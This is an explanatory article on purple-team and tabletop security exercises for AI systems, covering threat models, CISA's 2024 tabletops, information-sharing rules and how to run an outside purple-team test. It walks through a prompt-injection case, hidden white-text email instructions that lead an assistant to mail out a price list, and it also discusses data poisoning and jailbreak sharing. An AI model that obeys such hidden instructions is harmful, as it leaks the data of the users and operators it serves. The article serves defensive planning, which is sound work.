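# Purple-team and industry tabletop exercises for AI security

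## What the two kinds of exercise test in an AI system

An AI security exercise is a rehearsal in which an organisation tests how well it can protect the AI systems it builds or uses. The two main kinds are purple-team and tabletop exercises. In a purple-team exercise, a red team, which plays the attacker, and a blue team, which detects, stops and investigates attacks, work together openly on real or replica systems. They go through the attacks one by one to see what the defences catch, and improve the defences on the spot where they can. A tabletop exercise is a discussion, with no attacks on any system. A facilitator describes an invented incident as it unfolds, and participants from one or more organisations say what they would do.

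Both kinds of exercise were in use before they were applied to AI. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) described the tabletop for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when the stock example was a power failure in a data centre. AI changes what attackers can steal or corrupt and gives them additional ways into a system.

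### What attackers want, and four ways to get it

A developer's most valuable possession may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) adds training data, training methods and model designs as targets for theft, and notes that an attacker may instead want to disrupt training or put the model out of service. A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without a break-in by distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training its own model on them. The copy gains those abilities without the safeguards, as Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

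A company that rents an AI model holds the data that the model can read, though usually not the model's weights. Often it has also connected the model to tools such as a mailbox or a file store. An attacker who can steer the model's behaviour can use both the data and the tools.

Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in material an AI system reads, to make it act against its operator's or user's wishes. Suppose a firm gives its employees an AI assistant that reads their mail, searches internal documents and can send messages. A stranger emails a sales manager and includes, in white text on a white background, an instruction to find the current price list and send it to an outside address. When the manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden instruction and sends the price list. The attack works because the model receives the manager's request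 and the stranger's text as one stream, with no reliable boundary between them. Meserole uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination that puts private data at risk, namely access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. The firm's assistant has all three. Removing one would help but would make the assistant less useful. For example, it would handle mail poorly if it could not open messages from strangers.

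Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. If the firm retrains its assistant on old customer complaints, anyone who can file a complaint can plant examples there, and the damage may surface months later on an input that nobody thought to test. A third-party model can cause similar harm if someone altered it before the firm downloaded it, or if its file contains malicious code that runs when a program loads it. Insider theft needs no AI skill, because an engineer who is authorised to open the weights can copy them and leave. Filters on incoming mail don't prevent this. The defences are access limits, monitoring of large transfers and staff vetting, which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in its agenda for the field.

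The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined an AI cybersecurity incident in its January 2025 playbook, written after tabletop exercises with industry in 2024. An incident is an event that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or creates, or of information stored on any of these. Because the definition includes the word "imminently", a poisoned email sitting unread in an inbox at the firm already qualifies.

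*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, kept CISA's wording as a working definition. It separated attacks on AI from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, such as inventing facts or helping with a bioweapon. The distinction is not always clear. If the assistant sends the price list to the wrong customer by mistake, the slides would class this as a malfunction, although the firm has lost the same document as it would in an attack and the blue team would find much the same trace in its logs. An organisation planning an exercise has to decide whether to include such cases.

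It also has to decide what its investigators should preserve. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, argues that incident response must cover prompts, retrieval sources, tool permissions and decision authority as well as models and data. The firm's case supports this, because an investigator who saves the server logs but deletes the suspicious email destroys the evidence of what caused the incident.

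### The threat model

A threat model is an organisation's written account of who might attack it, what they want, how they could get it and which defences stand in the way. One entry for the firm could run to four lines:

- Who: a competitor for the same contracts, with a small budget and no access to the firm's network.
- What they want: the current price list.
- How: a mail with hidden instructions, which the assistant follows when an employee asks for a summary.
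- Defences: a filter that strips invisible text from mail; a rule that the assistant may write to outside addresses only after the employee approves; an alert to the blue team when the assistant opens a price file and then sends something out.

Each entry is a guess until someone checks it, and the firm revises it as findings come in. Sinha and colleagues advise testers to estimate the value of each AI asset, and how likely someone is to exploit it, before the work starts. The first of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written by Microsoft staff, is similar: understand what the system can do and where people use it. A model that poses a modest risk as a writing aid becomes a serious risk when it can search the file store and send mail.

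### One weakness under six kinds of test

"Red teaming" has two meanings in AI, and confusing them costs buyers money. NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate a likely adversary's attack on an organisation's security and to demonstrate which defences work. Many people in AI use the term to mean testing a chatbot for harmful answers. Testers write prompts, often over several turns and in assumed roles, to draw out what *Reality Check* (2025) calls "undesirable model outputs". One risk manager interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) compared the work to moderating internet content in advance. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes an automated version in which one model produces the attacks, the target model answers and a third model judges the answers.

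Such a test could show that the firm's assistant refuses to draft a threatening letter. With some adaptation, it could also show how often the model follows an instruction pasted into an email. It would not show whether the price list would leak, because that depends on a filter, a permission and an alert outside the model.

Sinha and colleagues give figures for this gap, based on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on red teams in conventional cybersecurity. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the conventional papers reported exploiting an AI component. So complete a split is unlikely to be due to chance, though published papers are a poor guide to what companies do in private. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge because attackers target the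 weakest component, whether or not it is AI. Their opponents hold that AI differs in kind from software, and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. For a deployed assistant, the case for merging looks stronger. The mail attack moves from text to permissions to the network, so testers who examine only the model miss the later steps. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticizes companies for testing only what they have already built, whereas red teaming began as criticism of a plan.

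A penetration test does cover the surrounding software. NIST's glossary defines *penetration testing* as testing in which assessors "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system", typically under specific constraints. The assessors send the firm a malicious email, receive the price list and report the vulnerability. The firm then knows that the attack route in its threat model works and that the filter and the approval rule both failed. It learns little about the alert unless someone asks the blue team what it saw that day.

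In a blind red-team test, the blue team does not know that a test is under way, so it behaves as it would in a real attack. TIBER-EU, the European framework for testing banks in this way, requires at least twelve weeks of active red teaming, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025). Secrecy also causes problems. Defenders who believe the attack is real may shut down systems that the business needs, or call the police, and the ECB lists both among the circumstances in which a bank may have to tell the blue team about the test. And if nobody notices that a price list has been stolen, the firm learns that it failed to detect the theft, but not whether the filter, the logs or the people were at fault.

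In a purple-team exercise, the two teams look for that answer together. The *ART Purple Team Guide* (2026) from DNB, the Dutch central bank, has the red team replay its attack step by step and explain its methods, while the blue team detects, responds and adjusts its detection rules. Each test case pairs an attack step with the defence that should block or report it. For example, the red team sends the mail, and the filter should strip the white text. If the text gets through, both teams find out why, change the filter and send the mail again. As with any live attack, the teams first agree on rules of engagement, a written statement of what the testers may touch, when they must stop and who may stop them.

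One successful block in a replay proves little, because an AI model may ignore the hidden instruction four times and follow it the fifth. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend randomised, varied trials. They also observe that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so the more useful test cases may begin after the injection has worked. Meserole divides an AI agent into the model, the harness (the software built around it), the environment it runs in and the tools it can call. The model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, but fixed rules can govern the environment and the tools. The firm would therefore assume that the assistant has accepted the hidden instruction, and check whether the approval rule still stops the outgoing message.

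A purple-team exercise cannot show whether the blue team would notice an attack it wasn't expecting, because the team knows what is coming and where to look. The ECB accepts anything from tabletop discussions to specific technical testing as purple teaming, so readers should check whether an exercise described this way included any tests on a system.

The tabletop starts from the assumption that the theft has happened. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Department of Homeland Security, classes a tabletop as a discussion in response to a scenario, held in a "no-fault environment". At the firm, the facilitator reads out injects, which are new pieces of information introduced at set points in the story. One is that a customer has received a rival offer that undercuts the price list line by line. A later one is that the assistant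 opened the file on Tuesday. Participants then have to say who may switch the assistant off for 400 people, whether the contract obliges the supplier to hand over its records, and when to tell customers. A red team sending a trick email would never have reached these questions. But a tabletop relies on what participants believe, so if the head of IT says the firm keeps the assistant's logs for ninety days, the discussion continues on that basis even if the true figure is seven.

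A functional exercise would expose the error, because staff have to perform their duties in a simulated environment, including fetching the logs. In HSEEP, a "drill" practices a single function, such as cutting off the assistant's access, while a "functional exercise" practices several functions together in real time. A scenario drives the action, so the firm learns how fast it can respond but not whether its filter would have caught the mail.

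The balance between live testing and discussion is different for other attacks. Poisoned data may show its effect only after a training run, so a full live replay is slow and costly. The two teams can instead plant marked examples to see whether the data checks reject them, then discuss the aftermath in a tabletop exercise. For insider theft, a red team can copy a dummy file as large as the model weights, but the personnel and legal departments need to talk through a scenario, such as one involving an engineer who resigned last week.

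Standards for these exercises are still underdeveloped. Gekker and colleagues consulted leaders and experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier AI red teaming second and incident-response playbooks third among the most cost-effective projects for the field. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to AI developers, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. The durations in the table for blind and purple-team tests come from banking, and shorter tests may be enough for a small firm.

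| Question | Format | Typical length | Who must be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give harmful answers? | Chatbot test | Varies; testers can repeat it after each update | Testers, or an attacking and a judging model |
| Can an outsider get at the price list? | Penetration test | Depends on the scope | Assessors, with the system owner within reach |
| Would the blue team notice without warning? | Blind red-team test | At least twelve weeks of active testing (ECB) | Red team, a control team that knows of the test, an uninformed blue team |
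| Which attack steps do the defences catch, and what would fix the rest? | Purple-team exercise | One day, or often two to three (DNB), plus preparation | Red team, the analysts who watch the alerts, the lead of the control team, system owners as needed |
| Does everyone know who decides what? | Tabletop exercise | Two to eight hours; two to four for senior staff (Grance and colleagues) | Facilitator, a note-taker, everyone with a role in the plan |
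| Can staff carry out the plan? | Functional exercise | Several hours to several days (Grance and colleagues) | Staff with operational duties, controllers, evaluators |

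## Who takes part, what outsiders add and on what terms they share

An exercise can only draw on what its participants know. If a question falls to a department that sent nobody, the other participants guess, and their guess may be recorded as the actual plan. The firm whose AI assistant mailed out its price list can illustrate the roles.

### The roles, and what fails without them

The sponsor is the senior person who pays for the exercise, approves the rules of engagement and can order changes afterwards. A security team can organise an exercise without a sponsor, but it then cannot make the sales department accept an approval step that slows down its mail.

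A facilitator keeps a tabletop on its objectives. Without one, technical staff may spend forty minutes on how the white text got past the filter and run out of time before anyone asks who will tell the customers. A purple-team exercise needs a coordinator for a similar reason, because the red team wants to start the next attack while the blue team is still searching its logs for the last one.

Attackers may need to know models to write a hidden instruction that works, and networks to continue the attack once the assistant obeys. Someone with an attacker's experience should check a tabletop scenario beforehand, because participants who spot an impossible step stop taking the rest seriously.

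The defending side should include the analysts who watch the alerts as well as their manager. The manager knows that the firm has an alert for price files, but the analysts may know that it goes off sixty times a day and that they close it without reading it.

Model engineers are the people who built or configured the AI system. Security staff can disconnect a server without them, but may not know whether the assistant has stored the hidden instruction in its memory, where it would remain after the mail is deleted. They also cannot easily tell whether last week's version of a retrained model is free of poisoned examples. The firm rents its assistant, so the engineers who could answer these AI-specific questions work for the supplier and would be absent from an in-house exercise.

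Without a lawyer, participants may agree to inform customers "once we know more" when the contracts require notice within two days. Legal advice also matters before the exercise, because a court may later order the firm to produce its written record of known weaknesses. Communications staff check whether the firm could put out a statement as decided, including who would draft it, who would approve it on a Sunday, and whether the drafter would use the assistant that is under suspicion.

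Only executives can make some decisions, such as switching off the assistant, so without them the other participants have to predict what they would decide. But an analyst may be reluctant to mention unread alerts in front of the chief executive. A separate session for executives avoids this problem, as long as someone tells them about the alerts.

Observers watch without taking part. Organisers can leave them out more easily than anyone else, but then fewer people are free to notice what the players overlook, and whoever runs the next exercise has to learn the job from the paperwork instead of by watching. An observer from a regulator or a large customer can harm the exercise, because participants may start defending the firm's reputation.

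In the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an AI developer's own technical, legal and security teams are expected to lead the response to an incident. They may call on outside lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors, and in serious cases on government agencies. A company that exercises only with its own staff is therefore rehearsing with a smaller team than it would have in a real incident.

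### Who attended the CISA exercises

The two tabletop exercises that CISA ran in 2024 are the best-documented attempt to put such a wider group in one room. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with industry, led both. For the first, in June, more than 50 people met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. CISA named thirteen companies:

- Suppliers of AI models, chips, data, software or cloud computing: Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI.
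- Suppliers of network or security products: Cisco, Cranium, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence.

The FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense and Justice took part. Officials from other countries also participated, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. CISA did not disclose the scenario.

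All thirteen companies sell technology. CISA named no banks, hospitals or power companies, which would have to keep working while a supplier repaired its model. It promised to bring in companies that build AI into critical infrastructure for the second exercise, later that year. Scale hosted that exercise at its San Francisco headquarters and counted more than 90 experts from government, finance, technology and leading AI companies. CISA used it to test a draft of its playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*.

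CISA later named AI developers, banks, security firms and government agencies as partners who contributed to the playbook, but some of them may not have attended either exercise. The companies at the first exercise are known, but CISA described the participants only as AI experts, so it is unclear whether they included lawyers or anyone who would have to speak to the press.

### What outsiders add

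People usually argue for mixed attendance in general terms. Scale, for example, says that "no single organization can solve these complex challenges alone", which is hard to dispute but gives an organiser little help in choosing whom to invite. The argument combines at least four separate claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Outsiders may know attacks that the organisation has never met. Kyle Wilhoit of Palo Alto Networks, who took part in the first CISA exercise, told Axios that it let people discuss threats they were seeing and speculate about future ones, and that it helped identify potential new threats. He gave no example, and his employer sells protection against such threats. The split that Sinha and colleagues found between AI and conventional red teams is better evidence, though indirect, because each group should have something to teach the other. Members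 of the Frontier Model Forum have also exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. This suggests that companies hold jailbreaks that others lack.

Partners can also correct false assumptions about what they would do. The firm's head of IT may count on the supplier to hand over the assistant's records within an hour. If the supplier's engineer takes part, she can explain that the records contain other customers' data and that her legal department would need three days. The firm could not have learned this from internal discussion. The reasoning is convincing, but there is little public evidence of exercises correcting assumptions in this way. CISA published statements from ten company representatives the day after the first exercise, and none named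 an assumption that had turned out to be wrong. They said they were proud or honoured to take part and praised collaboration. Because the statements were written for a press release, the omission is weak evidence either way.

The evidence is more specific on contacts. Clayton Romans, then an associate director at CISA, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency and companies work out whom to call in each other's organisations after an AI incident. He was speaking for the organiser, but the claim is modest and concrete, and a four-hour meeting could plausibly achieve this. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers in its issue brief that organisations can respond better if they already have relationships with the outside parties they will need.

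Contacts go out of date, so a list of names from 2024 would need checking before anyone relied on it. Cisco has since bought Robust Intelligence and Palo Alto Networks has bought Protect AI, two of the thirteen companies. CISA has changed too. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which member companies exchange threat intelligence, sees fewer alerts coming from the agency and attributes this to cuts in staff and money, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The White House also left CISA out of its new AI task force, which experts cited in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) say could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

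The remaining claim is that a joint exercise reveals shared suppliers. Suppose five banks each plan to switch to a second AI assistant if the first fails. Each plan looks sound until the banks compare them and learn that all five back-ups run on the same model in the same cloud. The conditions for this exist, since Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all on the attendance list, supply much of the rest of the industry. This is a good reason to include shared suppliers in a scenario, but none of the participants' published comments mention finding such a dependency, so the benefit hasn't yet been demonstrated.

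### Why participants hold back

Everything on this list depends on people saying useful things in front of one another. *Thoughts: CISA JCDC.AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the doubts about this of Joseph Lucas, an AI security practitioner who took part in a CISA exercise. He still thought CISA had run the exercise very well, wanted more exercises, and called himself an early and continuing supporter of JCDC.AI, the part of the collaborative that deals with AI.

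He complains that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve, because there are many kinds of information and many possible relationships between the party that has it and the party that wants it. He would first ask each organisation what information it lacks and what it would gain from having it. Participants might then find that they already have enough channels and that the "perceived risks of sharing information currently outweigh the potential benefits".

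The mix of participants adds to those risks. Lucas points out that a broad collaborative may include a company's partners, customers, competitors and suppliers. A cloud provider that describes a weakness to help its customers also reveals it to rivals competing for their business. Companies may also view the Department of Justice differently from the Department of Defense, and agencies sometimes struggle to share data even with each other. Lucas could imagine turning to any one of the participants at times, but he found it hard to define a protocol for sharing the same information with all of them.

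This objection is strong against a broadcast but much weaker against the narrower exchanges that Lucas himself suggests. After the theft of its price list, the firm could send four different messages. The labels in the last column come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which uses colours to mark how widely recipients may share information.

| Recipient | What the firm sends | What it leaves out | Limit on passing it on |
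|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's supplier | The malicious mail and the assistant's log of that request | The prices | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| CISA | The hidden instruction, the sending address, the product and version | Employees' names, the prices | TLP:AMBER |
| Other companies in its industry | The hidden instruction and the sending address | The firm's name and what it lost | TLP:GREEN |
| Customers whose prices leaked | Which of their own prices got out, and when | The method of attack | The contract with each customer |

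The same message would not suit all four recipients. The supplier needs the log to repair its product, but a competitor could use it to work out who the firm's customers are. An organiser can test these messages in a tabletop exercise by asking participants to write them, which soon shows who is unsure what they may send.

CISA's playbook offers another remedy for fear of embarrassment. A company can report to the agency, which can pass the information on without naming it. This anonymity works well in the price-list case, because thousands of firms might have received the same mail. A large AI developer is easier to identify, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a detailed account of a flaw in one of them could reveal the source to anyone in the business.

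Lucas also wonders whether AI incidents differ enough from other security incidents to need their own arrangements. He suspects that the sharing structures of fields such as finance and health care can adapt. Meserole, speaking for the Frontier Model Forum, similarly told Congress that existing channels, including industry sharing centres, should take in information about advanced AI, and that this would be quicker than setting up new institutions. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), however, reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with NVIDIA, has announced plans for a new institution, the Shared AI Findings Exchange.

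### What AI developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's own channel comes closest to a working answer to Lucas. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the sort of group he describes, since they compete with each other and some also buy computing from each other. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year settling the scope of an agreement with the companies' experts and lawyers. All its members signed the agreement in March 2025.

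The agreement is voluntary and lets members share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. The second is threats, meaning attempts to get into or manipulate a model, and details of who is behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks.

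The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security, including red-teaming exercises, improvements to incident-response plans, and the repair of weaknesses in a member's own systems. A member that learns of a new jailbreak from a rival may turn it into a test case but may not use it in a sales presentation. The Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that a vague mandate overwhelms participants with material they can't use. It adds that under such a mandate, the people who most need a warning may never get it because nobody has the job of receiving it.

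The Forum reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols, and that this has led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. These are the organiser's own statements, and the Forum gives no count of items shared and no example of an attack that a warning prevented. Outsiders can therefore accept that the channel is in use but cannot judge how much it helps.

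The firm with the price list could not join the Forum's arrangement in any case. In May 2026 the Forum was still working to extend the arrangement to other developers of advanced AI and exploring what it might share with governments. Banks and other businesses that rent models depend on what their suppliers choose to tell them, so they have a reason to invite those suppliers to an exercise.

### Labels and non-disclosure terms

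TLP labels are the lightest of the controls on shared information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the current version, which has four colours and one stricter variant:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people present.
- TLP:AMBER allows recipients to tell colleagues and clients who need to know. TLP:AMBER+STRICT confines the information to the recipient's own organisation.
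- TLP:GREEN allows them to tell their wider community, such as other security teams, but not to publish.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Whoever supplies the information chooses its label, and recipients must ask before sharing it more widely than the label allows. An overly strict label can stop the firm from fixing a problem the exercise has found. For example, if the supplier's engineer reveals under TLP:RED that the assistant's logs are kept for only seven days, the firm's head of IT cannot tell the absent colleague who would have to negotiate a longer period. A good organiser asks before the session closes whether the engineer will relax the label for that one fact.

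TLP labels are a convention, and anyone who breaks one loses trust and future invitations. A non-disclosure agreement adds the threat of legal action. For an exercise, it should specify whether participants may reveal that they attended, who keeps the notes, and who may read the after-action report. It also has to limit what recipients may do with what they learn. Otherwise, the firm might cite the engineer's seven days against the supplier when the contract comes up for renewal, and the supplier would send someone less candid next time. The Forum's list of permitted uses addresses the same problem among AI developers.

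A private agreement cannot cancel a legal duty to report an incident, which matters if a participant uses a recent real incident to illustrate a point. The Forum warns that organisations will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing forum can expose them to reporting requirements. A facilitator can reduce this risk by keeping the discussion to the invented incident and telling participants beforehand to take real ones to their lawyers.

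### Competition law

Competition law applies whenever rivals meet privately, whatever the purpose. Two AI developers run little risk in telling each other which network addresses an attacker used, but they would run a considerable risk if they agreed during a tabletop to drop the same customer. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 joint statement that they did not regard antitrust law as an obstacle to properly designed sharing of technical threat information, which they distinguished from sharing prices and business plans.

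Distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, makes the distinction hard to keep. The attacker is often a paying customer, or many accounts posing as customers, so a discussion of how to stop attacks soon becomes one about which customers to refuse. According to Legis1, Meserole said at the June 2026 hearing that antitrust constraints had prevented even basic talks within the industry on how to counter distillation. Yet the blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing methods of detecting distillation through the Forum. Both accounts could be right if the companies share the signs of an attack but don't discuss a joint response.

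In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, particularly about distillation. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would go further by exempting companies that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith. It would also cover some coordination on strategies that involve delay. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026) records that a separate bill on antitrust law and sharing information about these risks was introduced in July and went to the House Judiciary Committee. Until such a proposal becomes law, it is sensible for any exercise that brings AI developers together to include a lawyer with authority to interrupt.

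### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The United States already has a law that removes some of these risks, usually called CISA 2015 and distinct from the agency CISA. According to Engadget's *Congress let a key cybersecurity law expire this week*, the Act protects companies from antitrust liability, regulatory enforcement and private lawsuits when they share threat information, and exempts what they give the government from freedom-of-information requests. It covers sharing between companies as well as with federal agencies.

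The protection covers only "cyber threat indicators", roughly the technical signs of an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures" against them. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, which takes some work when the evidence is a log of employees' conversations with an assistant. The Act also does not authorize boycotts, price-fixing or the exchange of customer lists, so it offers little protection to AI developers who want to agree on which accounts to close.

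Exercise findings only partly fit the definition of an indicator. In a purple-team exercise with an outside partner, the hidden instruction that got through the filter would probably count as one, but much of what makes a tabletop valuable probably would not. A remark such as "We wouldn't ring you until the second day" describes a company's habits rather than a particular threat, so the non-disclosure agreement has to protect remarks like that.

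In early December 2026 the Act was in force under its latest extension, which runs to 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, let it expire again on 30 January 2026 and renewed it four days later, according to Cybersecurity Dive and the law firm Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December House leaders introduced a stopgap spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again.

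Few people in this dispute object to the information-sharing law. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused a long renewal unless it comes with limits on government pressure over online speech. The Trump administration wants a multi-year renewal, and 35 business groups asked for ten years in a letter described by Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House put a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none.

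Accounts differ on how much the interruptions have hurt sharing. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, Alger (2026) quotes Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security company Suzu Labs, as saying that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse until they knew the protections were back. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations that were new to sharing or about to share more. The two accounts are compatible, because members of an established alliance have contracts and habits to fall back on, whereas a company considering its first exchange has to persuade its lawyers from scratch. When the Act first lapsed, Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable predicted that more lawyers would get involved and progress would slow, especially on new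 agreements.

A cross-industry exercise tends to need new agreements because it is meant to bring together organisations that don't yet work with each other. Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act for a few years and add terms for AI in that time, including distillation attacks, although he thinks the present definitions could cover much of what companies need. An organiser planning an exercise for 2027 cannot wait for that, and would do better to draft terms that will still apply if the Act has lapsed by then.

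## Running an external purple-team exercise, step by step

In an external purple-team exercise, an organisation hires an outside red team to work with its own blue team. The steps below follow the firm with the AI assistant from choosing a target to writing the report. Many of them come from European banking, where regulators have set out the procedure in detail, and they need some adapting for AI.

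### Choose one part of the threat model

An exercise of a few days can test only one entry in a threat model thoroughly, so the firm chooses the stolen price list. It has good reason to think the attack realistic. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how researchers at Aim Security Labs found in early 2025 that an outside email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data.

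Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025), banks choose which functions to test by considering, among other things, how much the daily business relies on a function, whether it could be replaced and which other functions depend on it. Those criteria suit a bank that wants to protect its payments. For a first test of an AI system, the firm could instead ask which defences it relies on but has never seen work. The approval rule for outside mail is a good candidate, because no later defence can stop the price list from leaving.

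The firm then turns the entry into a target the red team can reach, which testers call a flag. Here the flag is a dummy price list arriving in a mailbox the testers own. A flag this definite prevents later disputes about whether the attack succeeded.

### Choose the outside team and its access

The firm should look for testers who know both models and networks, and should also check the testers' own security. Their notes will contain working attacks and a list of the firm's weak points, which a thief could use immediately. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the testers' staff and assessing their security before giving them access.

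How much the testers may see is a separate decision. The same paper uses a scale of three access levels that Jacob Charnock and others proposed. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the paper in May 2026.

| Level | What outsiders can see or change | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | It resembles an outside attacker's position and exposes little |
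| AL2, grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, and the operator's standing instructions to the model; sometimes they may retrain it on their own examples | They find more weaknesses and get more out of the model |
| AL3, white-box | The weights, the training data and internal security documents | It probably gives the most accurate assessment of risk |

Testers with black-box access can easily misread a result. They might see the assistant ignore a hidden instruction and credit the model, even though the mail filter had removed the text before it reached the model.

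More access also gives the test itself more ways to cause harm. Hurel and colleagues rate these risks as low, medium or high for each type of access. Their ratings include the following:

- Sending prompts and reading answers carries a high risk that someone gets round the model's safeguards, and a medium risk of theft by distillation.
- Reading the model's internals carries a high risk of theft and of accidental exposure.
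- Changing the model is the riskiest type overall, with high ratings for tampering, for loss of safeguards and for access that outlasts the test.
- Access to the model's tools and connected systems carries a medium risk of prompt injection and a high risk that someone keeps a way in.

The last of these matters most to the firm, because its testers will work with the assistant's connections to mail and files. The paper presents its ratings as indicative, basing them on published research and consultations with 39 experts. It covers outside evaluators of AI developers' closed models, not purple teams, and Google supported the project. The firm can therefore use the levels with more confidence than the ratings.

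Two incidents in the paper show what can go wrong. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. A developer can prevent such a leak by letting testers work on the weights only in an environment that blocks copying. In 2025 thieves stole access tokens belonging to a chatbot that Salesloft's customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. To guard against a similar theft, the developer can issue credentials that expire automatically on the last day of the exercise.

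Only the supplier can grant white-box access to a rented model, but the firm renting it can still show the testers the assistant's standing instructions and permissions, and the mail filter's rules. The firm has to decide separately how much to tell the testers about the model and about its defences. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), organisations gain more from a test when they give the testers more relevant information, as long as an advanced attacker with more time could have found it.

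The case for giving testers full knowledge is even stronger in a purple-team exercise. Testers who have read the filter's rules can go straight to the kinds of text it misses. If they succeed, the firm learns that the gap exists, but not how long an attacker who hasn't seen the rules would need to find it. If the firm also wants to know that, it can first give the testers a day without the rules.

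### Decide between live and replica, blind and announced

A live test covers the real staff, the real settings and any faults that have appeared since the last check. It can also crash a system, lose data or disclose it, which is why the European Commission requires so many controls for live tests of banks. A replica removes most of that danger and lets the red team finish attacks it would have to stop on a live system.

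However, a replica may differ from the original in ways that affect the results. It needs the same model version, standing instructions, permissions and filter settings as the live assistant. If the supplier updates the model the following week, a result from the replica may be out of date. A sensible compromise is to run the risky steps on the replica, then repeat the harmless ones on the live system with the dummy price list. The live run shows whether the alert reaches the analyst on duty.

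It is harder to decide whether to test the blue team without warning. The defenders in a purple-team exercise know about it, so this requires a blind attack beforehand. The European Commission requires secrecy in bank tests because forewarned staff are likely to be more alert than usual, but a blind attack takes more time and can provoke a real emergency response.

The ECB describes two arrangements in between, which it uses when a blind test has to continue with the defenders' knowledge:

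- In "catch-and-release", the blue team knows that a test is under way but not necessarily what the attackers are after. It reports each suspicious sign to the red team, which confirms or denies that the sign is its own. If it is, the blue team undoes the block and the attack goes on.
- In a war game, the blue team also knows the flags and tries to keep the red team from them.

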